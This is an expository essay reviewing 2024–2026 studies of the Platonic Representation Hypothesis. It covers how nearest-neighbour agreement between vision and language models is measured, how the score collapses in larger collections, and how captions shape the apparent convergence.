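In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they differ in their training goals, data and modality (the kind of input, such as text or images). They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of a deeper reality.

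Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they took the ten images with the closest vectors in a vision model, and for its caption, the ten closest captions in a language model. The score is the average fraction of image-caption pairs that the two lists share, which would be about 0.01 by chance. They found that stronger language models scored higher when compared with vision models.

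Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, reran the test and got 0.135 for the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. On average, then, only about 1.35 of the ten neighbours matched. Two language models typically score around 0.5, according to Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*

The vision and language models have no raw input in common, so neither pixel similarity nor matching tokens can explain their agreement in the usual way. The inputs could still cause a little of it. Photographs of forests are mostly green and their captions contain words like "tree", so raw pixels and raw word counts might agree slightly more often than chance. But similarity inherited directly from the input should be easier to find in early layers, and Herbst and colleagues found that the agreement emerged mainly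 in later ones, with a peak of 0.143 between layer 21 of one vision model and layer 30 of a language model.

### Which part of the structure converges?

In February 2026, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* re-examined the trend in 204 pairs of vision and language models, using shuffled pairings to correct for width and for the search over layers. The correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, and the apparent convergence of overall structure largely disappeared. The correlation between ability and agreement about nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The paper therefore proposes a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on which inputs are close to each other.

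Koepke and colleagues argue that even this overstates the agreement, because comparing ten neighbours out of 1,024 images is a coarse measure. Suppose two models agree only on how to sort the images into 14 equally large topics, and order the images within each topic at random. Each topic has about 73 images, so a neighbour picked by one model has about a 10/72 chance of being picked by the other. The expected score is 0.14, almost exactly the observed score.

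This toy model predicts that the score will collapse in larger collections. With 15 million images, each topic would have over a million members, and the chance of agreeing on ten of them would be tiny. Koepke and colleagues found that the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they searched 15 million pairs for neighbours. It stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, which the toy model also predicts. A score of 0.008 is well above what 14 topics would give, but many of the remaining matches were near-duplicate images that their filter had missed.

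In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are closer together and models are less likely to pick the same ones. This is true, but it affects every pair of models, and pairs with the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The collapse therefore also reflects a real difference in how image and language models arrange fine details.

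More detailed captions don't make vision and language models agree as closely as vision models agree with each other. Koepke and colleagues used another AI model to help write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs, but agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Measured by RSA, which compares the ordering of all distances, agreement between vision and language models was only 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models. The figure was higher, at 77% to 85%, for the ordering of photographs within a single class. This result fits less well with the idea that the disagreement is mainly about fine detail.

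The replies also disagree about whether overall structure converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued in September that earlier comparisons had mixed up two questions: whether models agree about close or distant inputs, and whether they agree about relationships or exact distances. It measured relationships across the whole collection with the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every input. The overlap between two models' trees rose with model size, much as the overlap between their nearest neighbours did, and the two overlaps had a correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

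Shi and colleagues explain that close relationship by noting that every minimum spanning tree must contain the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest way to connect the input to the rest. These links made up about 88% of those shared by the vision and language trees. The tree is therefore mostly another measure of nearest neighbours, and adds little evidence of convergence on a larger scale.

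You et al. also required the distances on shared links to agree. They weighted each shared link by exp(−|log d − log d′|/τ), where d and d′ are the two distances after scaling, so a smaller τ is stricter. The neighbour score kept 39% of its original value at τ = 0.1 and 6% at τ = 0.01. They conclude that distances converge much less than relationships do.

If every shared link had the same mismatch, keeping 39% of the score at τ = 0.1 would mean that distances differ by about 10%. That may still be a large mismatch relative to how much distances vary, since distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar. At τ = 0.01, even a 1% difference lowers the score by about two thirds. The improvement with model size flattened as the test became stricter, which is more informative than the 39% figure.

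Shi and colleagues also question the February correction. The correction takes the best match over all pairs of layers, and the best match expected by chance depends on how many dimensions the activations effectively use. In the LLaMA-1 family, it changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they applied the correction at a fixed layer, either halfway through the model or at the end, the direction of the trend didn't change. It is therefore still unclear whether overall structure converges with scale.

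Even the original trend depends on the captions. When Koepke and colleagues measured ability with reasoning and knowledge tests, recent language models no longer followed the trend on the Wikipedia images. In November, Herbst and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between language models' general knowledge and their agreement with a vision model on carefully written captions, compared with 0.46 on the Wikipedia ones. The correlation was still 0.59 after they cut the careful captions to a tenth of their length, so it seems to depend on the captions being clean and describing the picture. Scores on school mathematics had no significant relationship with agreement.

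### What a caption gives away

A caption and its photograph have different raw forms but represent the same scene, usually because someone looked at the photograph and wrote down what was in it. A vision model has to recognise dogs in different positions, colours and lighting to group photographs of them, while a language model could group many of their captions by detecting the word "dog". Agreement between the two models may show that the vision model has learned a difficult category that the caption states outright.

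Pairing each image with only one caption also makes agreement easier. A photograph can have many accurate captions, and a caption can fit many photographs. When Koepke and colleagues added more captions for each image, or more images for each caption, the usual scores fell, even when they counted any caption or image from the right source as a match. They acknowledge that the drop partly reflects a weakness of the measure.

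The image–text results are good evidence that networks trained on pictures learn many of the broad categories that people name in text. Shared tokens or pixels alone don't explain this similarity, at least for the vision models. The results give little evidence that vision and language models compute those categories in the same way, and the models agree only weakly about details.

A direct test would be to replace the language model with word counts or averaged fixed word vectors, and compare these with the vision model on the same images. Any agreement that remained would require only simple text statistics from the language side. Researchers could also use captions that don't name what is in the picture, such as "The match was called off" for a photo of a flooded football pitch. A language model that placed this caption near other captions about floods would have had to infer the flood,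 which the caption doesn't mention.
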